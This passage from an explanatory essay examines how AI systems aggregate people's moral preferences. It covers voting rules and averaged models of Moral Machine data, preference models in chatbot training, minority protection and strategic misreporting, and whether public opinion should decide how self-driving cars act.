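Every such rule chooses the option with the highest average utility, though possibly in a tie with others. This holds for the normal model and for the ranking version of the logistic model.

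The proof compares each ranking with the one that results from swapping two options. In an invented logistic model, A comes first 50 percent of the time, B 33 percent and C 17 percent. The model then predicts these shares:

| A above B | Share | A and B swapped | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 33% | B, A, C | 25% |
| A, C, B | 17% | B, C, A | 8% |
| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 7% |

In every row, the ranking with A above B is more common. This always happens when A has the higher utility, because the random errors follow the same distribution for every option.

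Now suppose some rule chose B but not A. In each row, take the surplus voters on the left, such as the 8 percentage points in the first row, and swap A and B in their rankings. This moves only B up and only A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new table is the old one with A and B exchanged, so by neutrality A must win. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can choose B without also choosing A.

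The rules agree because the summary model treats the 1.3 million people as if they all had the same underlying utilities and their rankings differed only through random error. In such a population, the option with the most first places also wins a majority vote against each other option. The hundred voters above can't come from a population like that, since A had the most first places but lost to both B and C. Averaging removes this kind of disagreement, so the choice of voting rule no longer affects the result.

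### What the 98.2 percent compares

On Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Random guessing would match 50 percent of the time with two options and 10 percent with ten, so the ten-option result is at least as impressive.

These figures are good evidence that averaging preserves most of the decisions the individual models would reach together, but they don't measure agreement with people's actual answers.

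### Slight majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 60 percent of voters slightly favour option A, with a utility 0.2 higher than B's, and 40 percent strongly favour B, with a utility 1 higher than A's. A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, so the averaged model chooses B.

A vote among predicted answers gives the same result. Under the normal model, a voter in the larger group picks A 58 percent of the time and one in the smaller group 16 percent, so A gets about 41 percent of the answers (44 percent under the logistic model). Noothigattu and colleagues compared their averaged model with this kind of vote when there were two options, so this dilemma would count as a success. But if each voter cast one vote for the option with the higher utility for them, A would win with 60 percent.

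The table adds a more extreme population, in which 90 percent of voters favour A by 0.4 and 10 percent favour B by 5.

| What the rule combines | 60% at +0.2, 40% at −1 | 90% at +0.4, 10% at −5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities | −0.28, so B wins | −0.14, so B wins |
| Predicted answers | 41% for A, so B wins | 59% for A, so A wins |
| Settled preferences | 60% for A, so A wins | 90% for A, so A wins |

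Averaging utilities lets a tenth of the voters overrule the rest, because the difference in utility between two options can be arbitrarily large. A vote among predicted answers limits each voter's influence, since nobody can choose an option more than 100 percent of the time. This limit matters for the Moral Machine, where a model fitted to about fourteen answers can end up with very large weights.

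Consistent answers produce large utility differences, so whether B should win in the first population depends on whether consistency counts as strength of preference. A voter who picks A only 58 percent of the time may care little about the outcome, in which case it seems reasonable to let people who care more decide. But the voter may instead be tired or torn between two strong claims. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people with consistent answers tended to rely more and more on a single feature. Averaging could therefore give more influence to someone who follows one simple rule than to someone who weighs several considerations.

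Designers can reduce this effect by rescaling each voter's weight vector to the same length before averaging. If the options differ in only one feature, the differences of 0.2 and −1 become 1 and −1, and A wins. Rescaling also removes any real differences in how much people care, but without separate evidence of those differences, it seems easier to defend than giving one voter five times the influence of another.

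### Minorities that always lose

Losing a vote is more serious when the same group loses every time. Suppose the same 60 percent of voters disagree with the other 40 percent on 300 out of 1,000 dilemmas. If a majority vote decides each one, the larger group wins all 300. A model that correctly predicted every result would have a majority accuracy of 100 percent, even though the smaller group would have no influence on any contested decision.

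Averaging weights can produce more of a compromise. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how much of a compromise a minority gets. Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. They assumed that everyone in a group has the same weights, that the two groups' arrows are equally long, and that the options vary equally in every direction. The share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

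The table shows how many of the disputed cases the minority wins when everyone is honest, calculated from these assumptions.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a 40% minority | Won by a 20% minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| 120° | 67% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% | 6.0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it wins less as the groups disagree more. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's instead of turning the average towards the minority, and at 180 degrees the minority wins nothing.

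These percentages don't predict how a particular minority would fare, because real groups aren't uniform and real dilemmas don't vary equally in every direction. Feffer and colleagues expect the problem to persist when people within a group differ, but they prove their results only for uniform groups. Noothigattu and colleagues don't rescale the weights, so under their method a minority could do better than in the table if it answers very consistently, or worse if it answers carelessly.

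### Strategic answers

People who know how a system will combine their answers may have a reason to lie. Suppose a 60 percent majority cares only about the number of lives saved, while the minority also wants to protect people who cross legally. The majority's true weights for lives and legality are (1, 0). The minority exaggerates and reports (0, 1), as if only legality mattered. The majority can respond by reporting roughly (0.75, −0.67), pretending to prefer people who cross illegally. The average is then about (0.45, 0), so the car makes every decision as the majority wants.

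Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. If there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority therefore wins every dispute. Game theorists call this a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. For a minority with a share α of the population, one exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than

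180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

For a 40 percent minority, the limit is about 138 degrees. At larger angles, whatever the two groups report, at least one of them could do better by changing its report.

Strategic misreporting is unlikely to be a serious problem for the Moral Machine, because visitors choose between pictures instead of reporting weights, and one visitor among 1.3 million has almost no influence. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the average and the sizes of the groups, but each person would still have to find the effort worthwhile. The risk is greater when a few dozen people decide which organisations get food, since each has more influence and some have something to gain.

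Using the median voter's weight for each feature, instead of the average, discourages individuals from lying. But if voters fall into two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Preference models as voting rules

Developers of chatbots usually skip the individual models. They pool everyone's comparisons and train one preference model to score texts, which seems to avoid choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that it doesn't. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, standard logistic training ranks options by a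 version of the Borda count:

Borda(a) = the average, over the options b, of the share of answers that prefer a to b

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the model fits the data as well as possible, its scores rank the options by their actual win rates. This is because each option's average predicted win rate then equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

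The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. That can help when the goal is a compromise, but it can harm a minority with a lot at stake. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information has a utility of −0.1 for 80 percent of users and 2 for the rest. Including it is better on average, with a mean utility of 0.32, but leaving it out wins 80 percent of comparisons.

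In this example everyone always picks the option they prefer, so the answers don't show how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such answers, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover it if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every option, but it can fail when groups disagree about particular options. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average utility is always the better goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

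Adding options to the dataset can also change the Borda winner. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each half, x wins the Borda count with 6 points to y's 5. Without u and v, y wins with 3 points to x's 2. Both halves rank u and v directly after x, as they might rank slightly worse copies of x, so including u and v helps x win.

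Copies are common in chatbot data because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It works, but someone has to define "close", and different definitions can give different scores. Noothigattu and colleagues' averaged model doesn't need this correction under the Borda or Copeland rules, again because it assumes that everyone has the same underlying utilities.

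Some developers replace several people's answers to a question with the majority answer before training, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit voting rule from Borda to Copeland.

### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires a rule to rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first. The Borda count satisfies it, but a preference model that calculates scores from shared features may not.

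Suppose 55 percent of raters give a chatbot's answer 3 points for each example and −1 for each joke, while the other 45 percent give it −1 for each example and 3 for each joke. If raters compare answers that differ by only one example or one joke, the answer with the extra example wins 55 percent of the time and the answer with the extra joke wins 45 percent. A logistic model trained on these comparisons learns weights of 0.2 for an example and −0.2 for a joke. It gives an answer with one example and two jokes a score of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which ranks it below an answer with neither. Yet every rater prefers the answer with one example and two jokes, because it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the first group and −1 + 6 = 5 to the second.

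Nobody in this example compared those two answers directly. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that collecting more comparisons doesn't always solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model with linear scores can violate unanimity even when the training data include every rater's answer to every pair. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, so it may rank a unanimous pair the wrong way to fit the others better. The result covers a broad class of training methods, including the standard logistic one, and later work extended it to more complex models.

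The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. If each person's weights are correct, averaging them avoids these failures, because the average of positive utility differences is positive. In the case above, the averaged weights are 1.2 for an example and 0.8 for a joke, and the answer scores 2.8. This is a good reason to model people separately before combining the models, but doing so requires enough answers from each person.

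### What one answer per person hides

Pooled training treats each comparison as if it came from a different person, so it loses information about inequality. Suppose one policy gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about inequality would choose the first.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied how much each voter has to reveal to make such a choice possible. They assume that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, one comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest total utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary between voters. Two comparisons per voter, or one graded comparison, are enough to learn both, as well as the entire distribution of weights in the population.

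The claim about total utility doesn't contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, because the two rest on different assumptions. The proof allows any utilities, while Ge and colleagues assume that voters' utilities follow a weighted sum, which rules out many of the possibilities.

A second answer from each person can show whether an evenly split population consists of indifferent people or of two halves with strong opposite preferences. A Moral Machine session has thirteen dilemmas, so the data contain this information if researchers record which answers came from the same person.

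### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep several models instead of one. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarizing the voters as a mixture of a few models, which could preserve the difference between people who favour the young and people who favour the old. Their theorem wouldn't apply to a mixture, so voting rules could disagree again and the designers would have to choose one. Developers of chatbots can train a preference model for each group of users, or fit a collection of models so that the share of models preferring a text matches the share of people who prefer it. A chatbot can then show several answers or adapt to its user, but a self-driving car has to choose a single action.

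Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each option a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context strongly affects people's answers, an effect that more data won't remove. They tested the model on chatbot comparisons, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. It still detected the conflict between the two standards. In one version, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

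A system can use such distributions cautiously by choosing the option whose low-end score is highest. In the same study, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the best cautious model. The cautious model predicted which answers people found helpful with 66.2 percent accuracy, 2 points lower than the standard model. The method nearly gives a veto to any group with strong objections. This may be sensible for a chatbot that can decline to answer, but it helps much less in a crash where every option is terrible for someone.

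Another remedy is to pick one voter at random and follow that person's model, a rule known as random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40 percent minority wins 40 percent of disputed cases on average. Feffer and colleagues report the usual objections, that the rule leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. It can also miss good compromises. Suppose half the voters give three options utilities of 1, −1 and 0.9, and the other half give them −1, 1 and 0.9. The drawn voter's favourite wins, so the average utility is 0, although the third option would give everyone 0.9. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average utility.

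Some random rules don't protect minorities. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would win against theirs in an average majority vote. They are useful when majorities go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If all three margins are equal, each option gets a one-third chance. Among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries also have nearly the best worst-case guarantee for average utility when people answer very consistently. But if one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so a fixed 60 percent majority would win every dispute.

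A proportional rule could instead give the minority 40 of every 100 disputed decisions, preferably those that matter most to it. The system would need a record of past decisions and of who belongs to the minority. It would also treat identical cases differently. A patient might lose a kidney to someone whose claim the majority considers weaker, because it was the minority's turn. That is easier to accept for food deliveries, which happen often enough for the turns to even out. Flanigan and Si argue that proportionality concerns the whole pattern of decisions, so designers may not learn from ordinary comparisons that people want such a rule.

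Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values should also discuss them, so that they can change their minds before anyone combines their preferences. A charity's donors, volunteers and staff could hold this discussion in an afternoon, but it would be impossible with 1.3 million anonymous website visitors.

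## Whether predicted public opinion should decide

Even if a model predicted every person's answer perfectly and everyone accepted the rule for combining the answers, the designers of a self-driving car would know only what the public would choose in any crash. They would still need a reason to make the car do it. Researchers have given several reasons, but most justify less than they seem to.

### No agreed theory to use instead

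Noothigattu and colleagues turn to public opinion because ethicists haven't agreed on principles to program. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) don't want cars simply to obey the public, but they describe how deep this disagreement goes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians think one must divert it, while some deontologists think this would be wrong. Strict egalitarians should presumably flip a coin, which gives each of the six people an even chance. A designer who picks one theory also relies on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose judgments, like other people's, depend partly on how the question is worded.

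This is a good argument against giving any one theory sole control, but it doesn't show that public opinion should take its place. People also disagree about whether majorities should settle moral questions, so a designer who follows the majority is taking a side too. Theories with different principles also often imply the same answer in particular cases. Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist ethics all reject a preference for saving women over men, so a designer could rule out that preference without a survey.

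*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a more technical case for aggregation, which it rejects. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks uncertain outcomes consistently enough to count as maximizing expected utility, and that whoever decides for them all does so too. He also assumed that the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The decision-maker's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

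U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

With equal weights, this ranks options by their average utility, as Noothigattu and colleagues' summary model does. But the theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions, and the paper argues that people can be rational without meeting them. For example, someone torn between two careers may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. The theorem's utilities also differ from those a choice model estimates, which partly measure how consistently people answer.

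### When mistakes cancel out

Conitzer and colleagues' hope that a crowd's individual mistakes cancel out has a mathematical basis in the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question that has a right answer. Each judge is right with a probability of 60 percent, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

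Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. On average 60.6 judges are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number who are right falls about two standard deviations or more below that average.

The same arithmetic works against judges who tend to be wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Chance that each judge is right | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
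| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Researchers could tell which row describes a crowd only by comparing the crowd's answers with the right ones. They use a crowd because they have no agreed list of right answers.

Shared bias also breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a common prejudice misleads people on a quarter of all questions, so that each person is right 30 percent of the time on those and 70 percent of the time on the rest. Each person is then right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority of 101 such people is right on only about 75 percent of the questions, because it gets nearly all the misleading ones wrong, and a majority of a million people would do no better.

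Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine visitors may know little about the dilemmas or think about them too briefly, but expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the system combines the models of individual visitors. This is probably true of misread pictures and accidental clicks, and it gives a better estimate of what the visitors think. But even a perfect estimate of majority opinion would include any mistakes that most people share.

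### Giving affected people a say

Awad and colleagues argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the matter alone, partly because people who reject the cars' ethics may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. This is a reason to find out what the public thinks, but Awad and colleagues don't believe that policymakers must follow public opinion.

It also isn't clear which opinion the cars should follow. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group in which 76 percent of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But on a scale up to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it would protect them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. People may therefore not buy a car that follows their own moral judgments.

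The moral version of the argument appeals to democracy. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the voting system, acknowledges that it has limitations. He says its promise depends on "whether you believe that democracy is the right way to approach this", and he believes it is.

Democracy involves more than doing what most people want. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a law can be legitimate without majority support if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. Public support counts in a policy's favour, but other considerations can outweigh it. The Moral Machine data show which outcomes visitors preferred, but they don't come from that kind of participation. Visitors couldn't propose another option, argue with one another or repeal the outcome.

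Predicting public opinion more accurately wouldn't give people a say in the decision. Even if a model could predict an election exactly, cancelling it would still take something away from the voters. WeBuildAI comes closer, because its models vote on behalf of a few dozen people who deal with the charity and can complain about its decisions.

### A fallback for the remaining cases

Noothigattu and colleagues want aggregated opinion to be a last resort, after technical solutions and the law. They also hope that designers will gradually add ethical principles, starting with simple settings. These principles wouldn't have to cover every case, because the car could fall back on the public's choice.

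This position is much easier to defend, since the predictions never override a better-supported rule. But public opinion isn't the only fallback. A car can also brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, or choose at random among the options that the rules allow. The need for some decision doesn't show that the public's choice is better than these alternatives.

The remaining cases may also be very rare compared with more ordinary failures. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes one such failure. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street in Tempe, Arizona. A better ranking of victims wouldn't have saved her, because the software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

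### What opinion can show about right and wrong

LaCroix objects more to how researchers use the Moral Machine's answers than to collecting them. The survey shows which outcomes people prefer, but the fact that most people would do something doesn't imply that anyone ought to do it. A researcher who scores a machine by its agreement with those answers, and calls the score ethical performance, is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

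Defenders can reply by adding a premise, such as that widely shared intuitions are evidence of what is right, or that the public should decide whenever reasonable people disagree. Savulescu and colleagues accept a version of the first, in which an intuition about a case gives some support to a moral view, and more if people in different cultures share it, but none if it turns out to come from prejudice. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom they quote, thinks such intuitions probably come from abandoned religions, warped views of sex and the survival needs of past societies. A model's accuracy can't settle this dispute, because the model would predict the intuitions equally well whoever is right.

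LaCroix's other objection is that using a moral dilemma as a benchmark is a category mistake. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with known right answers, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Philosophers use dilemmas to bring out conflicting intuitions and find out which differences between cases matter, so a dilemma can be useful without having a right answer. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) goes further, arguing that any ethics benchmark presupposes that there are moral facts and that people can know them, which some philosophers deny.

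Individual accuracy is still a valid measure despite these objections, because it counts an answer as right when it matches what the respondent chose. But the objections mean the neural network's 76.8 percent can't be read as the share of dilemmas in which it does the right thing. They also apply to some questions more than others. Few people think there is no right answer when a car must hit either a dog or a child, and a designer can test whether a car obeys a traffic law without first showing that moral facts exist. The objections are a bigger problem for the claim that mistakes cancel out, because if a dilemma has no right answer, a majority can't converge on it, however many people vote.

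### Forced choices and considered judgments

Even a perfect model of people's answers predicts only their answers to the question they were asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much the Moral Machine's results depend on forcing people to choose. They split 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups and asked how self-driving cars should treat different kinds of people. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

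When participants had to choose whom to save, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option. In a third study, with 993 Americans, 89.9 percent preferred a car that uses only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also uses age, sex and status.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine's researchers pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which made equal treatment sound more attractive. Someone could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In Bigman and Gray's second study, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27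 percentage points lower than in the first study. Support for equality was still 92.6 percent for sex and 84.7 percent for status, but 53.1 percent wanted cars to favour people who obey the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who, after their thirteen dilemmas, moved at least one of nine sliders. Each slider covered one factor, and its middle meant equal treatment. Most visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers. Visitors' slider answers clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on status, where they had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but usually chose equal treatment on the slider.

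The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. The most common view, both in answers to Bigman and Gray's question and in the slider responses, is that cars should ignore sex, fitness and status. The results conflict on age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment, but the slider responses leaned towards sparing the young. Neither method is neutral on this point. Bigman and Gray's wording favoured equality, and each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it.

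A model that perfectly predicted the forced choices would have a car save a woman over a man, while one that perfectly predicted the responses in Bigman and Gray's study would have it ignore sex. Both predictions would be accurate. The question about equal treatment seems the better guide for designers, because they are writing a policy for many crashes rather than choosing between two particular people. But the responses to it are still quick answers to an online survey. Participants in these studies didn't have to give reasons or hear opposing arguments, and people often change their answers when researchers ask again.

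### Prejudices that an accurate model preserves

The Outline asked Procaccia whom his system would kill in various situations. The system would kill a criminal rather than a non-criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. Agrawal and colleagues' experiments also found that people protect criminals less than they protect others. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that crowdsourcing makes a machine "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are".

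Some of these preferences may result from the injustice they would reinforce. Awad and colleagues compared 98 countries and found that visitors from those with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred saving high-status characters (a correlation of 0.41). They suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral views, though the correlation doesn't prove that inequality causes the preference. A more accurate model would reproduce such a preference more closely.

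Savulescu and colleagues argue that some preferences shouldn't influence policy, however common they are. Smaller studies with trolley dilemmas have found that many people put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. Visitors to the Moral Machine weren't asked whether they would save members of their own ethnic group first. Many might have said yes, but designers still shouldn't program cars to follow that preference.

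Defenders of public opinion can reply that experts have prejudices too, and that the public may disown a bias when asked about it directly, as the slider answers on status suggest. Some of the harsher preferences may also be more than prejudice. People who give criminals less protection may sincerely believe that criminals deserve less, and might still say so after reflection. But courts impose punishments for a particular crime, after a trial. A car that gave a convicted thief less protection would add a risk of death that no court had ordered.

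This shows that popularity can't be the only test a preference has to pass, though it doesn't show that experts judge better than the public.

### Legal limits

Legislators can exclude some preferences before anyone counts them. Awad and colleagues compare their findings with the 2017 German rules on automated driving, which ban distinctions by personal features and forbid those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it. The rules give human life priority over animal life, as most respondents do, but leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

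Under these rules, most of the personal weights in a model of the Moral Machine data would be unusable. The remaining preferences between groups of people would concern their size, who is crossing legally, who is inside the car, and whether the car swerves. The strongest by far is to save more people, which a designer could write as a one-line rule without modelling 1.3 million voters.

The ban on personal features is also easy to check, because a car that never estimates anyone's age can't discriminate by age. But the ban treats all distinctions between people alike. It forbids favouring a child of ten over a man of eighty as strictly as it forbids favouring an executive over a homeless person, although many people would defend the first preference on reflection.

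Awad and colleagues warn that if governments refuse to favour children, they will have to explain why and will face a backlash when a car kills children. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the backlash could be smaller than the forced choices imply. The rule about uninvolved people may be harder to apply in other countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, and might not agree that such a pedestrian created the risk.

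### Filtering preferences through ethical theory

In *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019), Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell propose using public preferences only after screening them for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. In a 2021 paper, they turn this into a procedure adapted from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

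In the first stage, researchers discard preferences that depend on the wording or order of the questions, check whether the sample represents the population, and compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 percent of those who receive the diagnosis do so.

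In the second stage, policymakers and advisers compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject a preference, policymakers drop it, even if nearly everyone holds it.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with car crashes. Kantian ethics, as they describe it, rules out distinctions by personal features and might even require a coin toss to decide whether to save one person or five. Utilitarianism favours saving more people, and usually younger people, because they have more life ahead. Contractualism asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. They would want the larger group saved, since they are more likely to be in it, but would have no reason to prefer either sex. The preference for saving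 women therefore fails, while the preference for saving larger groups passes, with support from two theories and most of the public. In another study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin between five and one.

Age is harder because the theories disagree about it. In the same study, participants often preferred a coin toss when two infants had similar life expectancies, such as 40 and 41 years, but not when the difference was large. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise be programmed to respond only to large differences in age. They leave the details to further deliberation. The table compares this outcome with the alternatives.

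| Preference in the data | Follow the forced choices | Follow Bigman and Gray's respondents | German rules | Ethical filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger groups over smaller | Save more | Save more | Left open | Save more |
| Young over old | Save the young | Treat equally | Treat equally | Undecided, perhaps large differences only |
| Women over men | Save women | Treat equally | Treat equally | Treat equally |

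The filter gives a principled reason for using some preferences and ignoring others, but it relies mostly on the ethical theories. Using them, a designer could have rejected the preference for women without any data. The public's answers matter mainly when the theories conflict, and Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no formula for those cases. The result also depends on which theories the policymakers consider reasonable, so the original disagreement among ethicists remains in a milder form.

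The first stage could also be stricter. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's preferences as fairly robust, partly because visitors who read descriptions answered like those who only saw pictures. But the preference for sparing women nearly disappears when people can choose to treat men and women equally, so it doesn't look very robust.

Savulescu and colleagues worked through the car example themselves instead of testing the procedure with policymakers and citizens. *Collective reflective equilibrium algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* uses the same method to develop an algorithm for allocating ventilators in the pandemic. This is closer to something a hospital could use, but writing an algorithm doesn't test whether the people affected would accept it.

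### Deliberating before the vote

A citizens' jury is a small, representative group that studies a question and discusses it before reaching a view. Savulescu and colleagues would use these juries where feasible and give their conclusions to policymakers. The jurors would start their discussion from the survey data. For example, they could learn that most people save women when forced to choose between women and men, ask whether anyone can justify this preference, and change their minds.

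Under the jury theorem, discussion can raise or lower a majority's accuracy. People may learn facts and notice their own prejudices, which makes each of them more likely to be right, but they also influence one another, so their votes are no longer independent. Suppose 101 independent judges each have a 60 percent chance of being right, which gives their majority an accuracy of 98 percent. If discussion raises each judge's chance to 70 percent but makes them err together so often that they are only as useful as 11 independent judges, the majority's accuracy falls to 92 percent. If the judges instead start at 40 percent and discussion raises them to 60, the majority's accuracy rises from 2 to 75 percent, even with the same loss of independence.

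Deliberation is therefore most valuable on questions where people share a prejudice that they can recognize, and may be of little use where their first reactions are already sound. Unlike a list of clicks, it also produces reasons, which a policymaker can compare with the law or an ethical theory. However, few people can take part, and those who choose and brief the jurors gain a lot of influence.

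### Judging by the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether preferences are the right target. According to the paper, an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For example, an assistant should normally help its user, but it might refuse to help an angry user who wants to hurt someone, because a good assistant also respects other people.

Much of the data that developers collect already fits this description. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy. In the paper, their judgments therefore count as evidence about a standard. A preference model trained on such judgments estimates how well a text meets that standard, even if its developers describe it as learning what people want.

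The same approach could work for kidneys. Researchers could ask which patient a transplant coordinator should choose, instead of which one the respondent would prefer to save. A respondent who would privately favour someone from their own town might agree that a coordinator must not. The researchers could use the same features, choice models and measures of accuracy, but the model would learn a different weight for the patient's home town. Asking different respondents each version of the question would show how much the wording matters.

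The Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", already asks about a role to some extent, yet respondents still favoured high-status characters. Naming a role may therefore not be enough to make people set their own preferences aside. Someone also has to decide what the role requires, which the paper leaves to society. It suggests basing such standards on terms that people with different values could agree to, rather than on an equally weighted sum of their preferences. That may be feasible for a transplant coordinator, whose profession already has rules and is accountable to the public. Human drivers have traffic laws and a duty of care, but little established guidance on whom to hit when they can't avoid everyone.
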